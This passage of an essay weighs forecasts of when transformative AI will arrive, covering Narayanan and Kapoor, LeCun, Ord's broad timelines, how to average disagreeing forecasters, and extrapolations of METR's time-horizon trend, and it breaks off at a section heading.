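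The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies can skip most of the path. Anthropic can use a new model in its own research as soon as it has trained one, without designing a product or persuading customers. METR's assessment suggests that this is already happening. Narayanan allows for this possibility, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that prospect seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

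The exception makes the framework hard to refute. If AI transformed the economy in 2028 after an intelligence explosion, defenders could say the framework no longer applied. His claim about laboratory milestones has no such exception, so it is easier to test. For 2027 to 2029, Narayanan and Kapoor should expect model scores to rise much faster than the economic effects, and jobs to change gradually as people reorganise their work. They would be wrong if employers replaced most workers in many occupations at once, within a year or so of a breakthrough. A single model release would prove little either way. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people and interest in their essay surged, the two wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that anyone whom the disappointment had nudged towards their view might not quite understand the thesis.

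The argument lowers the probability of some short-range forecasts more than others, depending on their threshold for transformative AI. It lowers the probability most for forecasts of mass unemployment or a doubled rate of technological progress, and much less for Ord's other example, AI that could take over from humanity, because a system could become that dangerous before most businesses had changed anything.

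### LeCun's objection to language models

LeCun claims that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they get. One of his reasons is that text leaves out most of what people learn by looking at the world and acting in it. He estimates that in 16,000 waking hours, a four-year-old has taken in about as much visual data as the largest language models get from their training text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. By watching, the child learns how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them.

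He also objects to language models producing answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers from a mistake, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of staying on course. If *e* is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed building AI around a "world model" instead. Such a system would learn to predict the consequences of actions, largely from video and other sensory data, and plan by comparing those predictions.

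The formula fails if models can notice and repair their mistakes, and they evidently can. By METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of a set of twelve-hour software tasks, which a system that made unrecoverable errors at a steady rate per token could not do.

LeCun has also underestimated what models can learn from text. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when you push it. He did not believe that any text explained this, and he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

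Language models have also improved quickly on tests that people expected to remain difficult for them. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles designed to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the hardest problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years. A month after the set appeared, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25% of it.

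These results show that it is risky to predict that language models will never solve a particular puzzle. They do not refute LeCun's broader claim, because both tests use short problems with answers that a program can check, unlike learning a new job over several months or working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Patel's concession that models lack some learning abilities is close to part of what LeCun says.

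It is also unclear what would count as a language model. Developers now train their systems on images as well as text, use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason, and give them tools. A short-range forecaster can agree with LeCun without changing the forecast if he means only systems that learn to predict text. His claim is much bolder and easier to test if it also covers everything built around such a system.

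In January 2025, LeCun boldly predicted that the current approach would last another three to five years. He said that by January 2030 nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central component of an AI system. He would be wrong if the leading systems at the end of 2029 were still built around language models and could learn unfamiliar work about as well as people do. Erdil's laundry-folding robots would be early evidence against him if a language model controlled them, but not if they relied on the kind of world model he recommends.

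Even if LeCun is right, his objection does not settle when transformative AI will arrive. Researchers are already working on world models and other alternatives, with far more computing power than they had when work on language models began. Anyone who accepts his objection should give less weight to METR's trend, since it tracks a technology he expects developers to abandon. But to rule out transformative AI by 2029, they would also need a reason to think that the replacement for language models will take more than three years.

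## The case for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord thinks the disagreement among people like Kokotajlo, Erdil and LeCun is itself a reason for nobody to be confident of a date. They know the field well and have argued for years without agreeing on one. In *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, he concludes that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, and take seriously both the chance that transformative AI arrives next year and the chance that it arrives in the second half of the century.

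### Why Ord wants a broad distribution

Ord's first premise is that informed people disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range. Anyone who shares Amodei's near-certainty about 2030, for example, must think that colleagues who expect 2045 have almost no chance of being right. But Ord points out that if those colleagues are equally well informed and careful, they see things more clearly about half the time. Many of them also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

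Sceptics can also give too narrow a range of dates. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus states flatly that AGI will not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

Forecasters still disagree despite a lot of new evidence. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. Ord also cites surveys of thousands of AI researchers, whose expected wait for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. Individual answers still varied wildly. More recently, Kokotajlo's group moved its dates earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic, while Naam argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google showed real work falling further behind such forecasts every month.

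Ord's second premise is that many leading forecasters hold broad distributions themselves. If the people with the most detailed models aren't sure of the date, someone who has only heard their headline numbers has even less reason to be sure.

### How wide the forecasts are

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts, which had a median of 2030 but an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. (Kokotajlo has since moved earlier. In November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues put between 35% and 65% on this milestone before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.)

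Ord divides the March forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. He imagines a policy maker who hears this and replies, in effect, that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord admits that this undersells the forecast but thinks it much less misleading than the summary "four years", which most listeners would take to mean three to five.

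The width of Kokotajlo's interval makes his forecast look much less definite than it is. He put 63% on the current US presidential term and the next, which together end in January 2033. The interval is wide because of a long tail of late dates, and someone can be very unsure about that tail while holding a fairly definite view of the next few years.

Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is wider. It covers when AI will meet two of his thresholds at once, being able to take over the world and doubling the rate of progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. His median was still 2038 in July, when he spoke to the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, and he said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

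Other forecasts that Ord collects are just as broad. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI compiled in 2023, every 80% interval covered at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, as one reader of the essay noted, and his colleague Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published survey results with later dates for AGI. The median was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts gave that an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, and their median without the assumption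 is later than 2050.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a range of plausible outcomes for the years to 2030, from a plateau to rapid acceleration. The range doesn't include probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether acceleration has a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

### When somebody else's forecast should change yours

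Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. They have been equally reliable in the past, so neither has reason to assume that the other made the mistake, and each should become much less confident in their own answer. But if the second friend had answered $450, more than the whole bill, the first could reasonably conclude that the second had made a mistake.

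Thomas Kelly rejects the view that peers who disagree should always adopt a view halfway between theirs, because the original evidence still counts. If the first friend added correctly, her calculation is a good reason to believe $43 whether or not anyone agrees with her. This is hard to apply to AI forecasts because both sides think they reasoned correctly, and neither can check until the forecast dates have passed.

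Peers are also harder to identify in AI forecasting. The friends can judge each other by past dinners, but AI forecasters have very few settled forecasts of this kind to compare. Adam Elga, who defends giving peers equal weight, points out that people who disagree about a messy question usually disagree about many neighbouring questions too, which gives each grounds to think the other less reliable. Kokotajlo and LeCun disagree about what language models can learn, so each can cite that disagreement as a reason to discount the other's dates. Ord's argument is weaker here than it first appears, because people who accept that they should defer to their peers must still decide who their peers are.

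Disagreement matters even when forecasters have unequal expertise. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI by some date at 50%, and a rival puts it at 20%. If the first thinks the rival is a much worse judge and gives her own estimate four times as much weight, she should still lower it to 44% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%). To stay at 50%, she would have to give the rival's estimate no weight, which is hard to justify when the rival is a serious researcher.

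How much the forecasters' information overlaps matters even more. Suppose two forecasters both start at 10%, then study entirely separate evidence, and one reaches 20% while the other reaches 50%. The first one's evidence moved the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, multiplying them by 2.25. The second one's moved them from 1:9 to 1:1, multiplying them by 9. Someone who learns both, and whose evidence from the two is independent, should multiply the starting odds by both factors:

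(1/9) × 2.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%

That is higher than either forecast. If the two forecasters had instead read the same charts and judged them differently, a figure near their average of 35% would be more sensible. Most public forecasters are closer to the second case, since they study the same METR results and company announcements. Employees of AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't, but some also have a financial interest in the answer.

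Forecasters also influence each other, so a group of forecasts can contain fewer independent opinions than it seems to. In AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's boost to programmers' speed was doubling. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about every three and a half months, but he used five, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought it was slower. Averaging the three men's figures therefore counts Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions twice.

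In a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight participants had median dates for AGI of 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, according to the person who ran it. Five of the dates fell within four years of one another, but the people who gave them worked together and could easily have absorbed the same arguments. The other three dates spanned 55 years, so working at one institute had not brought everyone to the same view.

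Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all forecasters wrongly assume that long software tasks are a good stand-in for whole jobs, averaging more forecasts won't help. One person's methods can share an error too. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because three ways of predicting when AI would replace human programmers gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and he and his colleagues conceded that they might have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

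### What happens when you average two forecasts

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2029 and another gives 50%. Somebody who trusts them equally should give the average, 35%. On this single question, averaging produces a probability between the two forecasts, not a wider range of dates.

Two hypothetical forecasters agree that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035. The wider range of dates appears when they each give a full probability distribution.

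| Arrival | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| 2030–2032 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2033–2035 | 50% | 20% | 35% |

The cautious forecaster is 80% sure that transformative AI will arrive from 2030 through 2035, and the bold one is 80% sure that it will arrive from 2027 through 2032. Averaging their forecasts gives each of those periods a probability of only 65%, so anyone who relies on both forecasters needs a longer range to be 80% sure.

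Statisticians call a combination like this a mixture, and measure its spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the two forecasts have means *m*₁ and *m*₂ and variances *V*₁ and *V*₂, an equal mixture has variance

*V* = (*V*₁ + *V*₂)/2 + ((*m*₁ − *m*₂)/2)²

The first term measures the uncertainty the forecasters state, and the second measures their disagreement. If we place each period's probability at its middle year, both forecasts have a variance of 5.49. Their means are 1.8 years apart, so each is 0.9 years from the midpoint, and the disagreement adds 0.9², or 0.81, for a total of 6.30.

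The mixture here is wider than either forecast because the two have the same spread. When one forecast is much wider than the other, the mixture's width usually falls between theirs. For example, a mixture of Kokotajlo's March forecast and Ord's would have a much shorter 80% interval than Ord's alone, because Kokotajlo gave so little probability to the late dates that lengthen Ord's interval.

Ord suggests that people "could do a lot worse" than a mixture of the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo then moved his forecast later and Erdil moved his earlier, as one would hope if they took each other seriously, although they may simply have been responding to new evidence.

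### What readers of the essay replied

Few of the people who discussed Ord's essay online objected to a broad distribution as such. The most substantial reply came from a commenter who put about 25% on the full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. This commenter accepted the broad thesis but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates, partly because work aimed at them has more influence on the outcome. (Ord prefers a portfolio that hedges against early arrival without neglecting slow projects.)

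The commenter's account of deference is more useful for judging Ord's argument. Taking other experts into account made the commenter's distribution a bit wider and its median later, but it also raised the probability of very early dates. Someone who starts with a low probability of early arrival should raise it on learning that experts disagree, as the cautious forecaster does in going from 20% to 35%, though people often assume that the humble response is to expect AI later. The commenter also preferred to publish figures close to their pre-deference ones, so that others could defer to them without counting the same views more than once.

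Other readers complained that Ord's milestones combine several events. One doubted that AI's ability to take over, mass unemployment and faster technological progress would arrive together, and said a careful forecaster would need a separate distribution for each. Another doubted that anyone could tell when AI had become able to take over. Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. A forecast of when AI will replace 99% of remote jobs, he said, could depend on whether the law required humans in the last few, which has little to do with when AI becomes dangerous.

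That is a fair defence of a vague milestone, but the vagueness may account for some of the width in a forecast like Ord's. Better evidence about AI won't remove uncertainty about what counts as reaching the milestone.

### Is a wide range humble?

Ord bases his wide range of dates not only on expert opinion but also on his own judgements about AI, which are open to challenge. He told Wiblin that nobody knows how many more abilities AI must master after it passes the current tests. He also pointed out that the recent large gains came mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and the model can practise endlessly. An AI that learned to run a café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

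Without such judgements, appealing to disagreement can become a way to avoid the work. The result depends on whose forecasts you average: those of Kokotajlo's colleagues give a date around the end of this decade, while those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give one after 2050. Deciding how much weight to give each group requires a view about which understands AI progress better, and deference was supposed to answer that question.

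A very wide range is also hard to prove wrong. Transformative AI could arrive in 2035 or in 2100 and still fall inside Ord's 80% interval. But an unnecessarily wide range puts little probability on whichever year turns out to be right. If one forecaster gave the correct year 10% and another gave it 1%, the outcome supports the first over the second by ten to one.

Someone who gives substantial probability to 2028, 2038 and 2060 should also change their forecast noticeably when evidence favours one of those dates, and by more than someone who is nearly sure of 2045. Ord's median was the same in July as in March, which proves little because the period is short and he may have thought the new evidence balanced out. But if his median stayed at 2038 through several years of strong evidence for an earlier date, or for a later one, that would be a sign of stubbornness.

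Allowing for uncertainty can also bias a forecast in one direction. In August, Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead thought their model's predictions for automated programming were too confident, so he lowered the chance of it arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He listed "unknown unknowns" among his reasons. Allowing for unforeseen delays is sensible, and Lifland had found that a similar adjustment improved his earlier forecast. But unknown factors could also make AI arrive sooner than a model predicts, so always adjusting toward later dates assumes that those factors will mostly cause delays.

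Some forecasters are unsure even of their own distributions. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research. After looking at the numbers more closely, the commenter withdrew part of the comment and admitted that their views weren't very stable on reflection.

### What a wide range implies for the next three years

Any probability distribution over arrival dates for transformative AI assigns some probability to the next three years, even if it is meant to express that nobody knows. Suppose two people both say only that transformative AI will arrive between one and a hundred years from now. The first treats every year as equally likely, which gives a 2% chance of arrival within three years. The second spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a wait of one to ten years is as likely as one of ten to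 a hundred, which gives log 3 ÷ log 100, or 24%. Both claim almost complete ignorance, but their probabilities for the period a short-range forecast covers differ by a factor of about twelve.

Real forecasters with broad distributions differ less than that, though still substantially. These are their figures from the spring of 2026.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Could take over the world, and is doubling the rate of progress | 10% | within three years |
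| Kokotajlo | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28% | by January 2029 |
| Commenter on Ord's essay | Fully automates AI research | about 25% | within two and a half years |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. An AI that matched the top experts might need more time before it doubled the rate of progress, so Ord would presumably give Kokotajlo's milestone more than 10%. The rest is a real disagreement about AI, which accepting broad timelines doesn't settle.

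Even Ord's lower figure conflicts with the confident forecasts on both sides. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, which leaves roughly 80% for dates after 2030, when Amodei is nearly certain it will have arrived. Ord also can't agree with Marcus that AGI won't arrive before 2029. He gives a 10% chance that AI able to take over the world will arrive within about that time, so he must give AGI at least the same chance, unless AI could take over the world without being AGI.

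## The case that the probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy

Even a forecast with a very wide range of dates gives some probability to the next three years, and a government might want to plan around that figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using a related number, the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They conclude that such estimates are guesses, and that people trust them too much because they are written as numbers.

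Policymakers hear these numbers. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median view in a survey of AI researchers was "something like a 10% chance" of AI killing everyone (*The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore survey averages like this one. Averaging the answers doesn't make them reliable if none of the respondents had a sound way to reach an answer.

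Part of their argument is that in a democracy, a government that restricts the open release of AI models must justify the restriction to the people it burdens, whereas a company can act on a hunch. They therefore consider three things that could persuade a reasonable sceptic to accept a probability, which are past cases of the same kind, a tested theory, and the judgement of someone with a proven record.

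### Past cases and tested theories

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. Political events are harder to estimate this way. No country had left the euro as of 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit could still be compared with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

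This objection is stronger against some forecasts of timing than others. METR has measured a long series of AI systems, so someone who predicts next year's time horizon can check how far earlier predictions of that kind missed. Nobody can check forecasts of the full automation of AI research this way, because it has never happened.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare the large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. They consider the assumption in some forecasts that AGI will need about as much computation as the brain far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. Erdil's estimate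 from the brain has the same weakness, so on this point their argument applies almost as strongly to forecasts of timing.

### Can a forecaster earn trust?

Without past cases or a theory, policymakers must rely on a forecaster's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

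A good record on other subjects would not settle who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody should believe a forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year, even one who has called many elections correctly. Records also show very little about how well people judge rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if the two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% confident that the more accurate one would score better on a standard measure. This is because the 1% floor changes only 1% of the answers, and those by at most one percentage point.

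Giving both forecasters the same questions would help a lot, because luck would affect their scores in similar ways. By a similar calculation, they would then need to answer roughly 100,000 questions, which is still far too many for extinction risks.

Short-range forecasts of AI differ by much more. If a type of event happens 20% of the time, a forecaster who says 20% has about a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 50% after about two dozen independent questions. Questions about test scores, company revenue and new abilities can be answered within months, though one surprisingly good model can decide many of them at once. Even informal checks are useful. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave median waits of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do remote work. A later reviewer judged that Kokotajlo had expected somewhat too much progress in 2024 and that actual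 progress was substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of such milestones and agree that getting them right is evidence of skill. But they object that the milestones people can score are often too narrow to matter. Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. An excellent record of forecasting AI's exam scores is much weaker evidence of skill at predicting when AI will transform the economy.

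Asking forecasters about smaller harms, which people can observe and survive, could partly test their forecasts of catastrophe. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about losses from cybercrime and smaller AI accidents alongside a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Tetlock is also involved in a project in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths to a global catastrophe. These systems estimated the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2030 at below 0.5%. A good record on the small harms would make that figure more credible only if large and small harms have similar causes. Large and small asteroid impacts do, but an AI takeover might have little in common with an ordinary software accident.

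### What a percentage can mean

If 500 of an insurer's 10,000 young drivers crashed last year, their crash rate was 5%, a frequency anyone can check by counting. A forecaster can also get 5% by putting assumptions into a model or by deciding what odds would make a fair bet. These three figures deserve different kinds of scrutiny, even though they look the same.

A model's output is no more reliable than its assumptions, and even the people who built the model may not believe the output. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, published a detailed timelines model in December 2025. Halstead, who co-wrote it, later set his own odds below the model's.

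How a modeller combines uncertain inputs can matter as much as the inputs. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and argued that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a disaster requires two independent steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 100%. The probability of disaster is then equally likely to be 0.01%, 1%, 1% or 100%, so its median is 1% but its average is about 26%. Someone deciding how much to pay for protection should use the average, because a one-in-four chance of certain disaster is a serious risk even if the median is low.

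A betting judgement comes from weighing evidence without a formula. Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance by 2027, and 50% by 2034, that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If he means it, he should be indifferent to a bet in which he loses $1,000 if he is wrong and wins $3,000 if he is right, since his expected gain is 0.25 × $3,000 − 0.75 × $1,000, or nothing. (In practice, someone who thinks money might be worthless after AGI would want better odds.)

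The figures that Erdil and Kokotajlo gave Patel are also best understood as betting odds. The two disagree about how strongly the same evidence supports a software-only singularity, and there is no record of past singularities to show which of them is right. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the same kind of odds when he put the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

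Calling a probability a bet doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because a person can offer perfectly consistent odds without any reasons for them. Giving reasons helps more, because a sceptic can dispute each one, which is impossible with a 25% estimate alone. Alexander explains that AI already answers very hard questions but gets confused and acts poorly on its own, that the time-horizon trend suggests these weaknesses are shrinking, and that a shortage of computing power around 2028 could delay progress.

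People also state probabilities to make conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, advertised his successful predictions heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that stating a high "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will cause catastrophe, has become a way to signal membership among people worried about AI safety. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Listeners can infer from such an estimate that he is worried, but it is a poor input for a calculation. A forecast made for suspect motives may still be right, but the motives are a good reason to want the evidence behind it.

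### Waiting for the evidence

Cotra thinks the risk from AI is much larger than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but she has some sympathy for their demand for public evidence. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they would help a careful judge reach the truth. Such rules slow science down, but they let people with different starting beliefs agree on some facts. If governments relaxed these rules, she expects they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

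She worries that agreement will come too late. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. AI is changing much faster than the climate. In 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. By the time METR tried to test the tools of late 2025, some programmers were dropping out or changing their tasks to avoid doing their normal work without AI, which ruined the design.

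The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has the same worry, as the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026) shows. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

Arrhenius is a favourable example because his claim turned out to be right, and many other speculative claims did not. His case shows that waiting for consensus can do harm, but not that any particular speculation deserves action. But for a forecast of two or three years, waiting is a severe problem even if science moves ten times faster than it did on climate. Cotra still thinks researchers might agree on enough, soon enough, to support serious technical standards, partly because rapid progress gives them a lot to test.

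### Does refusing to give a number help?

In the podcast episode *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)*, Eli Goldfine expected superintelligence by 2032 but said the chance of doom could not be estimated because there was no reference class. The host, Liron Shapira, who puts his own p(doom) at 50%, replied that one could say this about anything. Shapira claims that nobody can opt out of Bayesian reasoning, in which people assign probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in.

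The practical version of this reply is that every decision implies a probability. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if transformative AI arrived by 2029. On expected cost alone, it is worth funding if the chance of arrival by then exceeds 10%. An official who rejects the programme as poor value is acting as if the chance were lower, even if she never states a number.

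This counts against treating the lack of a reliable probability as a reason to carry on as before. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to doing so when they urge governments not to restrict AI development and claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. One commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They answer that those who want to limit people's freedom should bear the burden of proof. That may be good politics, but a rule about who must persuade whom doesn't reduce the danger.

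But the reply doesn't prove as much as Shapira needs. The official's decision shows only that she is acting as if the chance were below 10%, which could mean 9% or one in a million. She might also have rejected the programme because she doubted it would work. She can't judge that from a forecast of when AI will arrive, because she also needs to know how much the programme would change what happens.

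The threshold for acting also depends on the decision. Colbourn (2026) argues in *AI Risk timelines* that people should treat the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median date, as their deadline. He is right that nobody should wait for a 50% chance of catastrophe, but 10% is just as arbitrary. The threshold could be as low as 1% for a minor precaution and above 30% for a very burdensome one.

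### Choosing without probabilities

Officials can sometimes avoid the argument over probabilities by choosing a policy that does tolerably well whatever happens. One such policy might be to prepare, with better security at AI companies, outside inspections and emergency plans.

| Policy | Loss if AI transforms the world by 2029 | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 40 | 5 |
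| Halt development | 20 | 50 |

Preparing has the smallest worst-case loss, so an official can choose it without estimating a probability. If the chance of transformation is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* from carrying on, 5 + 35*p* from preparing and 50 − 30*p* from halting. Preparing also has the smallest expected loss when *p* is between about 8% and 69%, so officials who believe the chance is 10%, 20% or 55% could start preparing without agreeing on the figure.

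There is some evidence that policies like this exist. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brought together proponents of two opposed views of AI's future. A summary of the article reports that they substantially agreed on policy priorities and on what to expect in the near term.

Planners also need to know what they are preparing for, and they can't learn that from a date and a percentage. In his 1996 book *Scenarios*, Kees van der Heijden describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or small machines. Lifland makes a similar case for detailed AI scenarios in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says a concrete scenario lets other people point to the steps they find implausible and helps those who accept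 it decide what to work on.

But planners cannot ignore likelihoods altogether. They have to decide which scenarios belong in the table, and an alien invasion is missing because almost everyone thinks it too unlikely. If planners considered only the worst case, they would have to protect against an invasion too. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn against multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, but ignoring probabilities can also lead to excessive precautions. Planners need at least a rough judgement that a scenario is not negligible, which is much easier to defend than a choice between 20% and 50%.

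Narayanan and Kapoor's test is stricter. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Better protection against hackers could pass, since it is useful anyway. But the "prepare" policy fails, because it costs 5 and gains nothing if transformation doesn't come. Fire insurance would fail for the same reason. Their test therefore favours people who think the risk is low, even though it seems neutral.

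Sometimes no compromise works. If preparing reduced the loss only from 100 to 95, it would not be the best policy at any probability. Carrying on would be best below about 38% and halting best above it, so an official who believed 20% would want to carry on, while one who believed 50% would want to halt. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a plan and that their probabilities are not hugely different. Yet Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. They also disagree about how future AIs would treat people, so better forecasts of the date might not be enough to make them agree.

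## How far a fitted curve can be extended

Anyone who distrusts betting odds can try to estimate a date from METR's chart instead. Suppose the time horizon was 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview. METR's original paper used a month of work, or 167 hours, as its landmark, which would take another log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings to reach. According to METR, the horizon has doubled every 89 days if the trend line starts in 2024, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 196 days if it starts in 2019. At those rates, it would reach 167 hours around March 2027, July 2027 or March 2028.

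A year's difference may not matter much to someone planning for the next decade, but projections from the three rates diverge quickly. The table extends each rate for three years from the same 16-hour starting point, using METR's unrounded doubling times.

| Doubling time | Growth over three years | Horizon in May 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 5,300 times | 42 working years |
| 131 days | about 330 times | 2.7 working years |
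| 196 days | about 48 times | 4.6 working months |

Three rates come from the same chart. The slowest gives an AI that can do a long assignment, and the fastest gives one that can do a whole career's work.

The starting value is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a month-long horizon is 13 months away starting from the bottom of that interval and 5 months away starting from the top. If it doubles every 196 days, those figures become 28 and 10 months. An error in the starting value shifts every later date by the same amount, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast, so it matters most for a claim about 2029.

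In November, METR measured a horizon of about a working week for recent models, which narrows the near-term range a little. Faisal gives the doubling time as 3.6 months, or 110 days. The month-long horizon is two doublings from the 40 hours reached in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. It would arrive around April 2027 at the 110-day rate and October 2027 at the 196-day rate. These dates are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones because the mix of tasks is different.

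### Why the starting date changes the slope

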